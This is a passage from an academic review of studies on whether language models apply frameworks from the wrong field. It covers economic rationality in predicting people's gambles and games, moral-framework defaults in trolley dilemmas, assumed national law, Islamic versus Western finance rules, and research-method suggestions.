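These results do not show whether models misuse frameworks, because no data were recorded on which framework each answer relied on. They do suggest that long answers to hard questions will vary a good deal, so researchers will need many samples to find a consistent tendency. Researchers also cannot apply the formula directly to most questions in history, because bias requires a defined right answer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models open-ended safety questions, they could measure only the variance. Historians may accept several explanations of one law, so the measure above compares rates of use instead of distances from a single correct answer.

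### The choice of baseline

A 27-point excess is measured relative to these 20 historians, and such a result can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Several studies had concluded that language models agree with one another more than they should. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst changes the baseline.

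The usual baseline for how often two models' results should match depends only on the models' accuracy. If two independent models are each right 80 percent of the time, they should both be right on 64 percent of questions and both wrong on 4 percent, so their results should match on 68 percent. Suppose instead that half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while each model gets 60 percent of the hard ones right. Each is still right 80 percent of the time, but their results now match on all of the easy questions and 52 percent of the hard ones, or 76 percent overall. The extra eight points come entirely from differences in the questions' difficulty, though they look like evidence that the models are similar.

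Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty in the baseline for two large collections of test results, covering 72 and 451 models. The models' apparent similarity shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The result also depended on which models were compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, these did not seem unusually alike, because the analysis attributed their shared errors to difficulty. The similarity appeared when they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. But they do not conclude that the similarity is an illusion, because models in the larger collection still clustered by developer, which difficulty could not explain.

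The measure of carry-over has the same weakness. Suppose researchers keep the first three questions in the invented example but take the baseline from economic historians, who give economic explanations in 50, 35 and 25 percent of their answers. The differences become +10, +5 and −15, so the average excess is zero. If the economic historians also did the rating, they might accept so many economic explanations that none of the three questions would remain. The threshold also affects the result. If "few" means less than half, the dowry question is included again and the original excess rises from 27 points to 32.5.

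Other language models would make a particularly poor baseline. If all of them had learned to explain customs in economic terms, each would look normal beside the rest, as OpenAI's models did when Jo and colleagues studied only those models.

Jo and colleagues advise analysts to choose baselines on theoretical grounds, repeat the analysis with every reasonable alternative and explain any discrepancies. The definition of carry-over partly determines the baseline because it refers to experts in the target field. But before seeing the model's answers, researchers should decide whether economic historians belong on a panel about the law of 1909. If the excess is large relative to historians in general but disappears relative to economic historians, researchers should report both figures. This result would mean that the model was reasoning like one branch of the field rather than like an outsider.

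### What cross-disciplinary benchmarks leave out

Several benchmarks test models on questions that span fields, and models tend to do worse on them. *Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, got 54.9 percent right. On average, the models answered 38.6 percent of the single-discipline questions correctly and 32.0 percent of those that spanned disciplines.

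Carry-over is only one possible reason for that gap. Questions that span disciplines may simply be harder, or may require more facts or more careful reading of images. Han and colleagues caution that the comparison does not establish a cause. When they sorted the wrong answers, the most common problem was imprecise reading of images, which accounted for a median of 33.4 percent of errors across models. Another 21.5 percent were cases of "prior knowledge override", in which a model relied on a familiar pattern instead of what the image showed. This resembles carry-over, but the familiar pattern can come from the question's own field. For example, a model answering a chemistry question might mistake the molecule in the image for a more familiar one.

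*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controls the mixture of fields more closely. Its 8,598 multi-turn sessions draw on 20 fields, with one to four in each session and a set weight for each field at every turn. For six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of successful sessions on problems with definite answers fell from 38.7 percent with one field to 28.1 percent with two and 27.1 percent with four. A stricter measure, based on how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer, fell with each added field.

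Gong and colleagues also record "domain confusion", which occurs when an answer draws on the fields in different proportions than intended. Suppose a turn calls for 70 percent biology and 30 percent economics. An answer could match that mixture and still use economics to settle the biological part of the question, and the benchmark would record no confusion.

*IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, all older than the current leaders, whether two papers could be combined into a promising interdisciplinary idea. The genuine pairs came from 335 papers that experts had identified as interdisciplinary. In one setting, Gemini 2.0 Flash approved almost all of the genuine pairs but rejected only about 42 percent of pairs drawn at random from different fields. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, rejected many genuine pairs. A model that approves almost any combination may also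 borrow frameworks too readily, but *IDRBench* did not test that. Two fields can be worth combining even if one field's framework is wrong for a particular question in the other.

Researchers could adapt these benchmarks by having coders label the framework behind each answer and asking experts in the target field whether that framework fits. They would need to review correct answers too, because a model can reach the right conclusion through an argument those experts would reject.

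## Do models assume that people behave as economic theory says?

Rational choice theory is easy to test because it makes numerical predictions. Researchers can give a language model and a group of people the same gamble or game and count how often each does what the theory predicts.

The meaning of such a count depends on the model's task. Suppose a woman has $100 and may share it with a stranger. Researchers can ask the model to split the money as if it were its own, to predict how much most people would give, or to explain why this woman gave $30. Only predictions and explanations can count as unwarranted carry-over, because they are claims about people that experts can judge. For example, the model might predict that most people would keep everything, or explain the $30 as an investment in the woman's reputation. If it keeps the whole $100 itself, it has made no claim about anyone else.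 *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests based on behavioural experiments, likewise separates predicting what a person will do from making a strategic decision on one's own behalf. Most of the research measures the choices models make, and very little of it asks them to explain other people's behaviour.

### Predicting which gamble people take

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested language models' predictions of people's choices with choices13k, a collection of 13,006 gambling problems. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues removed the problems with hidden probabilities or no feedback and used the remaining 9,831.

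Each problem offers two gambling machines. Suppose Machine A pays $5 for certain, while Machine B pays $12 half the time and nothing otherwise. Expected value theory, the simplest economic account of risky choice, multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. Machine B is worth 0.5 × $12 = $6 on average, so under the theory everyone should choose it. But people tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely, and perhaps 60 in 100 (an invented figure) would take the certain $5. Now suppose Machine B pays $80 with a probability of 5 percent. It is worth only $4 on average, but people tend to like long shots, so many would play it. A model that relied on expected value would predict too much gambling on the first problem and too little on the second.

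Liu and colleagues asked five models from the first half of 2024 which machine a person would choose, how many people in a group would choose each machine, and which machine the model would choose as a participant. They had the models answer either at once or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how the step-by-step predictions for a single person correlated with real choices and with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

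| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o predicted choices that followed the rule almost perfectly, while people followed it only loosely. But when GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with people's choices. Liu and colleagues also fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. In the theory that fitted best, the model weighed probabilities correctly in most cases and ignored them in the rest. A researcher who collected only immediate answers would have missed the economic template.

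However, predictions about one person are hard to interpret. If 60 percent of people choose the machine with the higher expected value, that machine is the best guess for each person. A forecaster who guessed it every time would seem to think everyone is rational, even if she knew about the other 40 percent. The question about groups avoids this problem because the model can answer with a percentage. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o still gave percentages close to 0 or 100, so both models did expect people to be more rational than they are. The average squared gap between their answers and the expected-value rule was about 0.07, compared with 0.26 for people's real choices.

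Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what a monkey would choose. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its monkey predictions matched real people's choices better (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55).

The wording of the questions may have caused part of the error. Every version said that the choice was made "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". This gives a model good reason to compare average payoffs, so the questions partly prompted it to use the framework. The phrase is also narrower than Becker's version of rational choice, in which money is only one of the things people value. Changing the person's age and sex made little difference to the predictions, but removing the phrase might still change them.

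Expected value is also an imperfect standard of rationality here. According to the prompts, participants receive a tenth of their winnings as a bonus, which cannot fall below zero. A machine that wins or loses $20 with equal probability has an expected value of zero, but its average bonus is $1. A certain $5 brings a bonus of 50 cents. Someone who cared only about the bonus would choose the riskier machine, which would be a mistake under the expected-value rule.

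### Economics or everyday inference?

People also tend to assume that others are rational. Jern, Lucas and Kemp showed this in a 2017 experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that a stranger liked a certain sweet. For example, the stranger might pick a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four sweets of other colours. Or the stranger might have to take the only bag available, which holds a black sweet and three others. The first choice is much better evidence that the stranger likes black sweets.

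Researchers calculate what a perfectly rational observer would conclude by assuming that the stranger usually picks whatever she values most, then using Bayes' theorem to infer her tastes from her choice. Participants' rankings correlated with this calculation at 0.98. When Liu and colleagues gave models the same task, GPT-4o's step-by-step answers correlated with the participants' rankings at 0.97. This task is closer to explanation than the gambles are, because it requires inferring the wants that led to a person's choice.

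The models' error could therefore have at least two sources. Models might have learned from economics textbooks to calculate expected values, or from ordinary writing that people generally do what gets them what they want. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways training could encourage that assumption about people. Editors remove mistakes from books and articles, so published text makes people look more logical than they are. Human raters may also reward replies that match their expectations of people rather than how people actually behave.

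The second version of the sweets experiment, which used electric shocks instead of sweets, supports the everyday source. People's rankings moved further from the rational calculation, and GPT-4o's answers were closer to those rankings (0.87) than to the best rational calculation (0.74). If GPT-4o were simply applying a formula, its answers should have been closest to the calculation.

The gambles are harder to explain this way. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people predicted that others would be less cautious, or less fond of risk, than they were. But those predictions erred only in degree, since people still expected others to avoid risk where they did avoid it. GPT-4o's predictions almost reproduced the expected-value rule. Everyday inference gives no reason to multiply $12 by 0.5, so the arithmetic probably comes from textbooks, though these could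 be mathematics textbooks as easily as economics ones.

Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, which they name as a limitation. Such data would help to separate the two sources. If people's predictions were as close to expected value as GPT-4o's, the model would be repeating a common mistake, and it would be misleading to say it borrowed a template from economics. The textbook explanation would look stronger if people's predictions were much closer to real behaviour. Even then, the model would have borrowed only an elementary version of economics. Economists would not defend its predictions, because they usually work with *expected utility*, which allows an extra dollar to matter less to someone who already has many and so permits caution.

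### Guessing what others will guess

Games also test prediction, because the best move often depends on what other players do. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. Game theorists call 0 the *equilibrium*, because a player who expects everyone else to pick it has no reason to pick anything else. Real players usually stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

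*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) repeated sixteen such experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, collecting 50 answers from each model in each experiment. The models generally guessed lower than people had, and the paper concludes that models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. An HSE University press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that the models often lose because they play "too smart".

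The figures only partly support this. People guess too high in this game, so a player who understands them should guess below their average. A model overestimates its opponents only if its guess is also below the winning number. The table compares the models' average guesses with roughly the number that would have won, which is the human average multiplied by the target fraction. All four games have 18 players.

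| Opponents and target | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students from various faculties, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students from various faculties, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
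| Conference audiences, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Llama 4 Maverick always guessed too low, sometimes by a wide margin, but only 11 of the 20 averages in the table are below the winning number. Against first-year economics students, the other four models guessed too high, as if they had slightly underestimated the students.

The prompt makes the guesses harder to interpret because it describes the model as playing to win, but also as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that followed the second instruction would try to guess as a student would, so its guess should be compared with the human average. By that standard, the models did make students too sophisticated, because all five guessed below the human average in every game against students in the table. A clearer experiment would have the model give both a prediction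 of the average and its own guess.

How people are described can change how rational a model expects them to be. In a two-thirds game with 24 players, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 8.5 on average against people who had scored high on a test of reflective thinking, and 27.9 against people who had scored low. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.4 and 24.9.

With only two players, a player who picks 0 cannot lose, whatever the opponent picks, because two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one. GPT-4o mini chose 22, explaining that a first-year student might pick a number around 50 and working down from there to 33 and then 22. According to *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, no model identified the simple solution in any of its explanations. Most people miss it too. In the original experiment, 10 percent of students and 37 percent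 of a conference audience chose 0.

Dolan also reports that among Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the larger ones guessed closer to 0. If this trend continues, larger models may play more as the theory predicts and less like the people they are supposed to imitate. But Alekseenko and colleagues mention that in another game, where players request sums of money, earlier researchers found models less sophisticated than people.

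Models can also be poor at predicting simple opponents. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that followed a fixed rule. The program repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. On average, people won 6.4 more rounds than the program, and the models won 6.4 fewer. This suggests that a model can know game theory and still fail to notice what the other player is doing. It doesn't show how rational the models think people are, because the opponent was not human.

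### How models choose for themselves

Studies of models' own choices seem to disagree about whether newer models behave more like people or more as economic theory predicts. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models sixteen classic questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. None of the models was newer than the GPT-4o generation.

In one preference question, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In a second situation, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both situations leave you with the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second, which violates expected utility theory.

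Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models find the statistically correct answer. Asking the models to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made both kinds of answer somewhat more rational.

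Some of the belief questions test for base-rate neglect, the error behind the prosecutor's fallacy. Avoiding this error is good reasoning, not carry-over. A model would show carry-over if, for example, it advised a juror to multiply likelihood ratios for an alibi without mentioning that the English courts object to this.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reported different results from a comparison of 20 models with 360 people. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all trained to reason at length before answering, chose almost exactly as a maximiser of expected payoff would. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the maximiser's, compared with less than 0.5 for models built mainly for conversation and 0.14 for people. No leading model closely matched people's choices, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them. Ge and colleagues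 also compared related versions of open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning probably caused most of the difference. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which they think exaggerated people's departures from the theory.

The two results are compatible. Bini and colleagues tested older models, before training for long reasoning became common. They also used famous questions, and a model trained on the original papers may repeat the usual human answer from them. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to reduce this risk. More recent data also suggest that models tend to follow expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 accepted 99 percent of gambles that were worth more on average than the certain option, and 3 percent of those worth less. The figures were 84 and 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83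 and 54 percent for the older GPT-4o mini.

Models can also pick up human biases from scientific papers. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the summaries of three reviews of *loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily. The more loss aversion a review reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the text described it as a bias. In a related experiment, the models copied people's preference for one of two invented currencies of equal value, but did so less when it would cost them more. The instructions for the loss-aversion test were to answer using only the text provided, so some copying was to be expected.

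Even when models and people make the same choice, they may weigh price and quality differently. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. All the models chose the better product more often when the purchase was presented as a treat rather than a practical necessity. Economists who study attention predict that the idea of a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Among the models for which this could be measured, only 26 percent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the influence of context.

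### Fairness, framing and control vectors

Some models are less selfish than economic theory predicts. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten downloadable models divide a sum of money with another player. If the other player refused the offer, the model kept everything, so a selfish player would offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half. Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

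Cook and colleagues described these choices with a formula. For offers of up to half, it is

value = share kept − α × (share kept − share given)

Here α measures how much a player dislikes having more than the other player. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an even split is worth 0.5, so a player splits evenly if α is above 0.5. Cook and colleagues cite an average estimate of about 0.42 for people. Of the nine models whose choices allowed an estimate, all but Llama 4 Maverick had an α between about 1.5 and 3.7, so those eight were much more averse to inequality than the average person.

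This generosity depended on how the researchers presented the game. When they described it as a currency trade with the same payoffs, offers moved towards zero. Several models also offered different amounts as players than they recommended as advisers. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45 percent but recommended about 1 percent. Advice makes a claim about what someone ought to do, so a moral philosopher could object to it in a way that would make no sense for the model's own move.

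The models gave reasons from economics whether or not they shared. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 percent cited "insights in game theory" about which offers people commonly accept. Gemma 3's explanation appealed to rational self-interest and predicted that the other player would accept a little rather than nothing. Both arguments apply to the better-known ultimatum game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the game the models played, a refusal costs the first player nothing, so she does not need to worry about being refused.

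Cook and colleagues also steered four models by changing their internal activations. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They then took the average difference between the activations that the two kinds of prompt produced as a direction, called a *control vector*. Adding the vector to a model's activations moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards an even split. The prompts all came from the currency trade, but the vector also worked in the original game. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when they applied the vector strongly enough.

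The experiment changed only what the models offered. Researchers could apply the same vector while a model explains the traveller's tip, to see whether its explanation changes too. If the explanation stayed the same, a model's own selfishness would be a poor predictor of the motives it attributes to others.

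## Which framework do models use when a question names none?

Studies of open questions about morality, law, finance and research have found default frameworks in each area, but no single framework that models use everywhere. The default often changed with the topic, the language of the question, or whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer. When researchers asked models to predict people's gambles, several models relied on expected value, but the questions mentioned maximising dollars, and most questions that people ask a chatbot contain no such hint.

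### Moral reasons before and after a choice

Moral philosophy has two large rival frameworks. *Consequentialism* judges an act by its results, so it usually favours saving five people over saving one. *Deontology* judges an act by duties and rights, and may forbid killing one person even if that would save five. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons models gave into these two frameworks. They wrote 640 versions of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. The choice might be between a boy and an elderly man, or between one girl and five elderly women.

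Their classification, MoralLens, lists 16 kinds of reason. Eight count as consequentialist, including saving the most lives and saving whoever will contribute most in future. The other eight count as deontological, including treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable and obeying the law. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the reasons in each answer. Samway and colleagues then scored each model by subtracting the deontological share of its reasons from the consequentialist share. A model with 60 percent consequentialist reasons and 40 percent deontological reasons scores +0.2.

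Each ordinary model answered in two ways, by reasoning step by step and then choosing, and by choosing and then explaining. The table gives the average scores across models.

| Difference between the people at risk | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| Social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| All dilemmas | +0.05 | +0.23 |

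Deontological and consequentialist reasons were almost evenly balanced before the choice, on average, and consequentialist reasons clearly dominated afterwards. These averages only partly support Samway and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning before the choice leans deontological and explanations afterwards lean consequentialist. The topic also mattered more than the order, since scores for age and gender differed by about 0.5, while scores before and after the choice differed by 0.18. Samway and colleagues suggest that people tend to discuss age in terms of years left to live, and gender in terms of fair treatment.

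A researcher who asked only "Whom would you save, and why?" would therefore report a more consequentialist default than one who asked the same models to think first. The models' choices also changed. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger group), they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. Models that chose first therefore saved fewer people but gave more consequentialist reasons, presumably citing benefits other than the number of lives, such as a doctor's future work.

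Samway and colleagues suspect that when a model chooses before explaining, it follows associations it has learned about kinds of people, then justifies the choice. In support, they found that models' choices correlated more strongly with reasons given beforehand than with reasons given afterwards. The earlier reasons are therefore a better guide to the choice, but this doesn't prove that they caused it. A test of default frameworks should decide in advance whether the model reasons before or after choosing, or try both orders and report the results of each.

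Some of the difference between the two orders could also come from the labelling. The researchers compared Gemini's labels with human ones only for reasoning that came before a choice, and only for two models. Several labels are also debatable. MoralLens counts rewarding someone's past contributions as consequentialist, although saving a retired surgeon because of the lives she once saved has nothing to do with future results. It counts equal treatment as deontological, yet models that mentioned equality more often also tended to save the larger group. An argument such as "every life counts equally, so save the five" moves from equality to a consequentialist conclusion, and labelling each reason separately would not capture that step.

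Training also affects which framework a model uses. Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to reason at length with the most similar models without that training. Five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons, by 0.03 to 0.34, and DeepSeek R1 gave slightly fewer. All of these models are much older than the current leading ones, so the balance may have shifted in either direction since then.

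Neither leaning would count as unwarranted carry-over. Both frameworks come from moral philosophy, and philosophers still argue about which is right.

### One model, several moral theories

The same model can also switch frameworks from one dilemma to the next. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, gave five classic problems to models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Seven of the eight would pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and most of them cited the smaller harm. But only Gemini would push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this also kills one person and saves five. Six refused because this would be direct killing or use a person as an instrument. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in both cases.

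All eight models answered that a man could steal an overpriced drug to save his dying wife. In an overcrowded lifeboat, seven left behind either the artist or the grandmother, usually giving the reason that this person would be least useful. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Seven models chose betrayal, and most of them gave the game theorist's argument for it. So GPT-5, for example, counted lives in the lever case, appealed to a prohibition in the footbridge case and calculated its own advantage in the prisoner's dilemma.

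Neuman and colleagues call this pattern "constrained pluralism". The models draw on many moral considerations, but usually only within limits set by avoiding harm and being fair. Changing frameworks between dilemmas isn't necessarily a fault, since people also treat the lever and footbridge cases differently. But these dilemmas are among the most famous in ethics, and Neuman and colleagues warn that models may repeat well-known discussions of them. The lifeboat answers are worth checking for carry-over because ranking people by usefulness is a template many moral philosophers would reject, though the study had no panel of philosophers to confirm this.

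Asking models to describe their own moral reasoning is a poor substitute for such tests. The models in this study placed most of their reasoning in the two highest of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, where people appeal to rights and universal principles. Neuman and colleagues treat this as a finding about how models present themselves.

### Which country's law?

A question about unemployment insurance can't be answered usefully without knowing which country it concerns. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese without naming a country. American companies developed four of the models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B), and Chinese companies developed the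 other three (DeepSeek-Chat and two small Qwen models). A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer relied on.

The method leaves out a detail and records how the model fills the gap, so it would work for explanatory frameworks as well as for a country's law, which is a set of rules. The table combines the results for all seven models, with and without an instruction to give only one answer.

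| Prompt | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| English, one answer only | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

In Chinese, the models assumed Chinese rules about half of the time, whatever the instruction. In English, they usually compared countries or kept to general principles, and American rules dominated only when the models had to give a single answer. Asking for one main explanation of a historical event could likewise create a default that users would seldom see. Researchers could check by also asking each question without requesting a single explanation.

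The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's country. When the models had to give one answer in English, those from Chinese companies chose American rules 81 percent of the time, and those from American companies 70 percent. Wang and Suresh can't say why language has this effect. Training text in Chinese may mostly discuss Chinese institutions, the translated prompts may differ slightly in meaning, or companies may add hidden instructions about location. Someone in Canada who asks in Chinese about her taxes may well get the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask where the user lives or say which country an answer applies to.

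### The right framework and the wrong rule

In finance, two sets of rules can give different correct answers to the same question. When a borrower pays late, the standards of AAOIFI, an Islamic finance body, call for a penalty that goes to charity, while American consumer-credit rules lead to late fees and further interest. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Right Frame, Wrong Rule*, collected 304 such questions and removed any wording that pointed to Islamic finance. Each question had four possible answers: one correct and one incorrect under Islamic rules, and one correct and one incorrect under Western rules.

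When the question gave no hint about the user, 11 of the 12 models mostly chose Western answers, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose Islamic ones 84 percent of the time. Elbadry and colleagues then added cues about the user's name, beliefs, job or location. The strongest cue was a direct request for an option that complies with Shariah, or Islamic law. The table shows how that request affected six of the models in English.

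| Model | Islamic answers without a cue | Islamic answers after the request | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 99% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8% | 97% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 96% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 63% | 75% |

The request led all six models towards the framework the user wanted, but the three weaker ones then usually chose a rule that was wrong within it. A test that recorded only the framework would have given Qwen almost full marks. Researchers therefore have to score the framework and the answer's accuracy separately.

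The weaker models were more accurate on Western finance than on Islamic finance. They were right about 80 to 85 percent of the time on questions that had only a Western answer, but over half of their Islamic answers were wrong on questions that had only an Islamic answer. Elbadry and colleagues suggest that models may prefer the framework in which they are more accurate, though they did not test this directly. If so, a model's default framework would partly reflect its competence, and better knowledge of history might also make it less likely to use economics on historical questions.

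The models seemed to respond to single words more than to the user's situation. Saying that the user worked at an Islamic bank raised the share of Islamic answers by 62 percentage points on average, and saying that the user was Muslim raised it by 49. Mentioning Ramadan fasting or religious giving raised it by about 30. Elbadry and colleagues had expected a mention of inheritance to raise the share a lot too, because Islamic law has detailed rules for dividing an estate, but it lowered the share by 8 to 11 points. The word "incentive" in a historical question might similarly prompt an economic answer, so researchers should vary the wording of their questions.

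Elbadry and colleagues also examined activations in eight downloadable models, using cases where a cue had changed a correct Western answer to an incorrect Islamic one. They copied activations from a run without the cue into a run with it, one layer at a time. Copying from early layers had no effect, but copying from later layers restored the Western answer in 59 to 100 percent of cases. This effect began between 55 and 84 percent of the way through the model, depending on the model and cue. In six of the models, the correct Islamic answer was ahead of the incorrect one in earlier layers but later fell behind, so these models may have learned the right rule and failed to use it. In the two Gemma 3 models, the correct answer had no early lead, so they seem more likely not to have learned the rule.

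Because the models picked from a list, the study doesn't show which framework they would have used in their own words. It also tested only Islamic finance. Experts accept both sets of rules, so a Western answer isn't unwarranted carry-over when the user has given no hint about which to use.

### Research methods and ideas

Language models also have defaults when they suggest how to do research. In *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 only the research question from each of 1,000 recent computer-science papers and asked how to study it. The AI models used in the papers' experiments were as varied as a set of 1,232 equally common models, but the ones suggested were only as varied as a set of 59 to 96. In particular, the suggestions left out many academic models that appeared only once in the papers.

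The three models also made similar suggestions. Their rankings of the options correlated with each other at 0.55 to 0.68, and with the papers' rankings at 0.33 to 0.56. This is another reason not to use other language models as the baseline.

Carlon and colleagues note that these were first suggestions, and that the differences don't show whether the methods were good or bad. Part of the gap is unsurprising because a thousand papers reflect the habits of many research groups, and any one group asked to plan a thousand studies would probably repeat itself too. The narrowing becomes a problem if many groups rely on the same few models.

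However, the choice of AI models is a choice of tools, and is weak evidence of how a model reasons. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) studied something closer to reasoning templates. It gave models the kind of research background that preceded real papers, then compared their ideas with those in the papers. A model labelled how each idea framed the opportunity, for example as a missing explanation or an overlooked failure, and whether the contribution was analytical, constructive, integrative or exploratory. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range than the human ones.

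That result suggests that models return to a few ways of framing a problem, but it doesn't show that those framings come from the wrong field. A biologist may have good reason to use the same kind of analysis in study after study.

### Stated worldviews

Another approach is to ask models directly how the world works. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave surveys from human psychology to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One survey had 42 questions, which each model answered ten times. The models agreed on about half of the 119 positions they could take. For example, they all said that both biology and environment shape human behaviour.

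In one survey question, models chose which kind of explanation best illuminates any complex phenomenon, such as "a historical event, a biological process, a social movement". The options were underlying causes and their laws, the particular context, the way parts fit into a developing whole, and the type of thing to be explained. The models' choice of causes and laws, called mechanism in the survey, was among the points on which they disagreed most.

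The question is a poor test of carry-over because it allows only one answer for three different fields. A historian might choose context and a biologist might choose mechanism, but a model that would adapt its explanation to each field can't indicate that in its answer. The models also chose mechanism less often after two copies of the same model had exchanged 60 messages on topics of their choice, so a default measured in a fresh conversation may not last through a long one.

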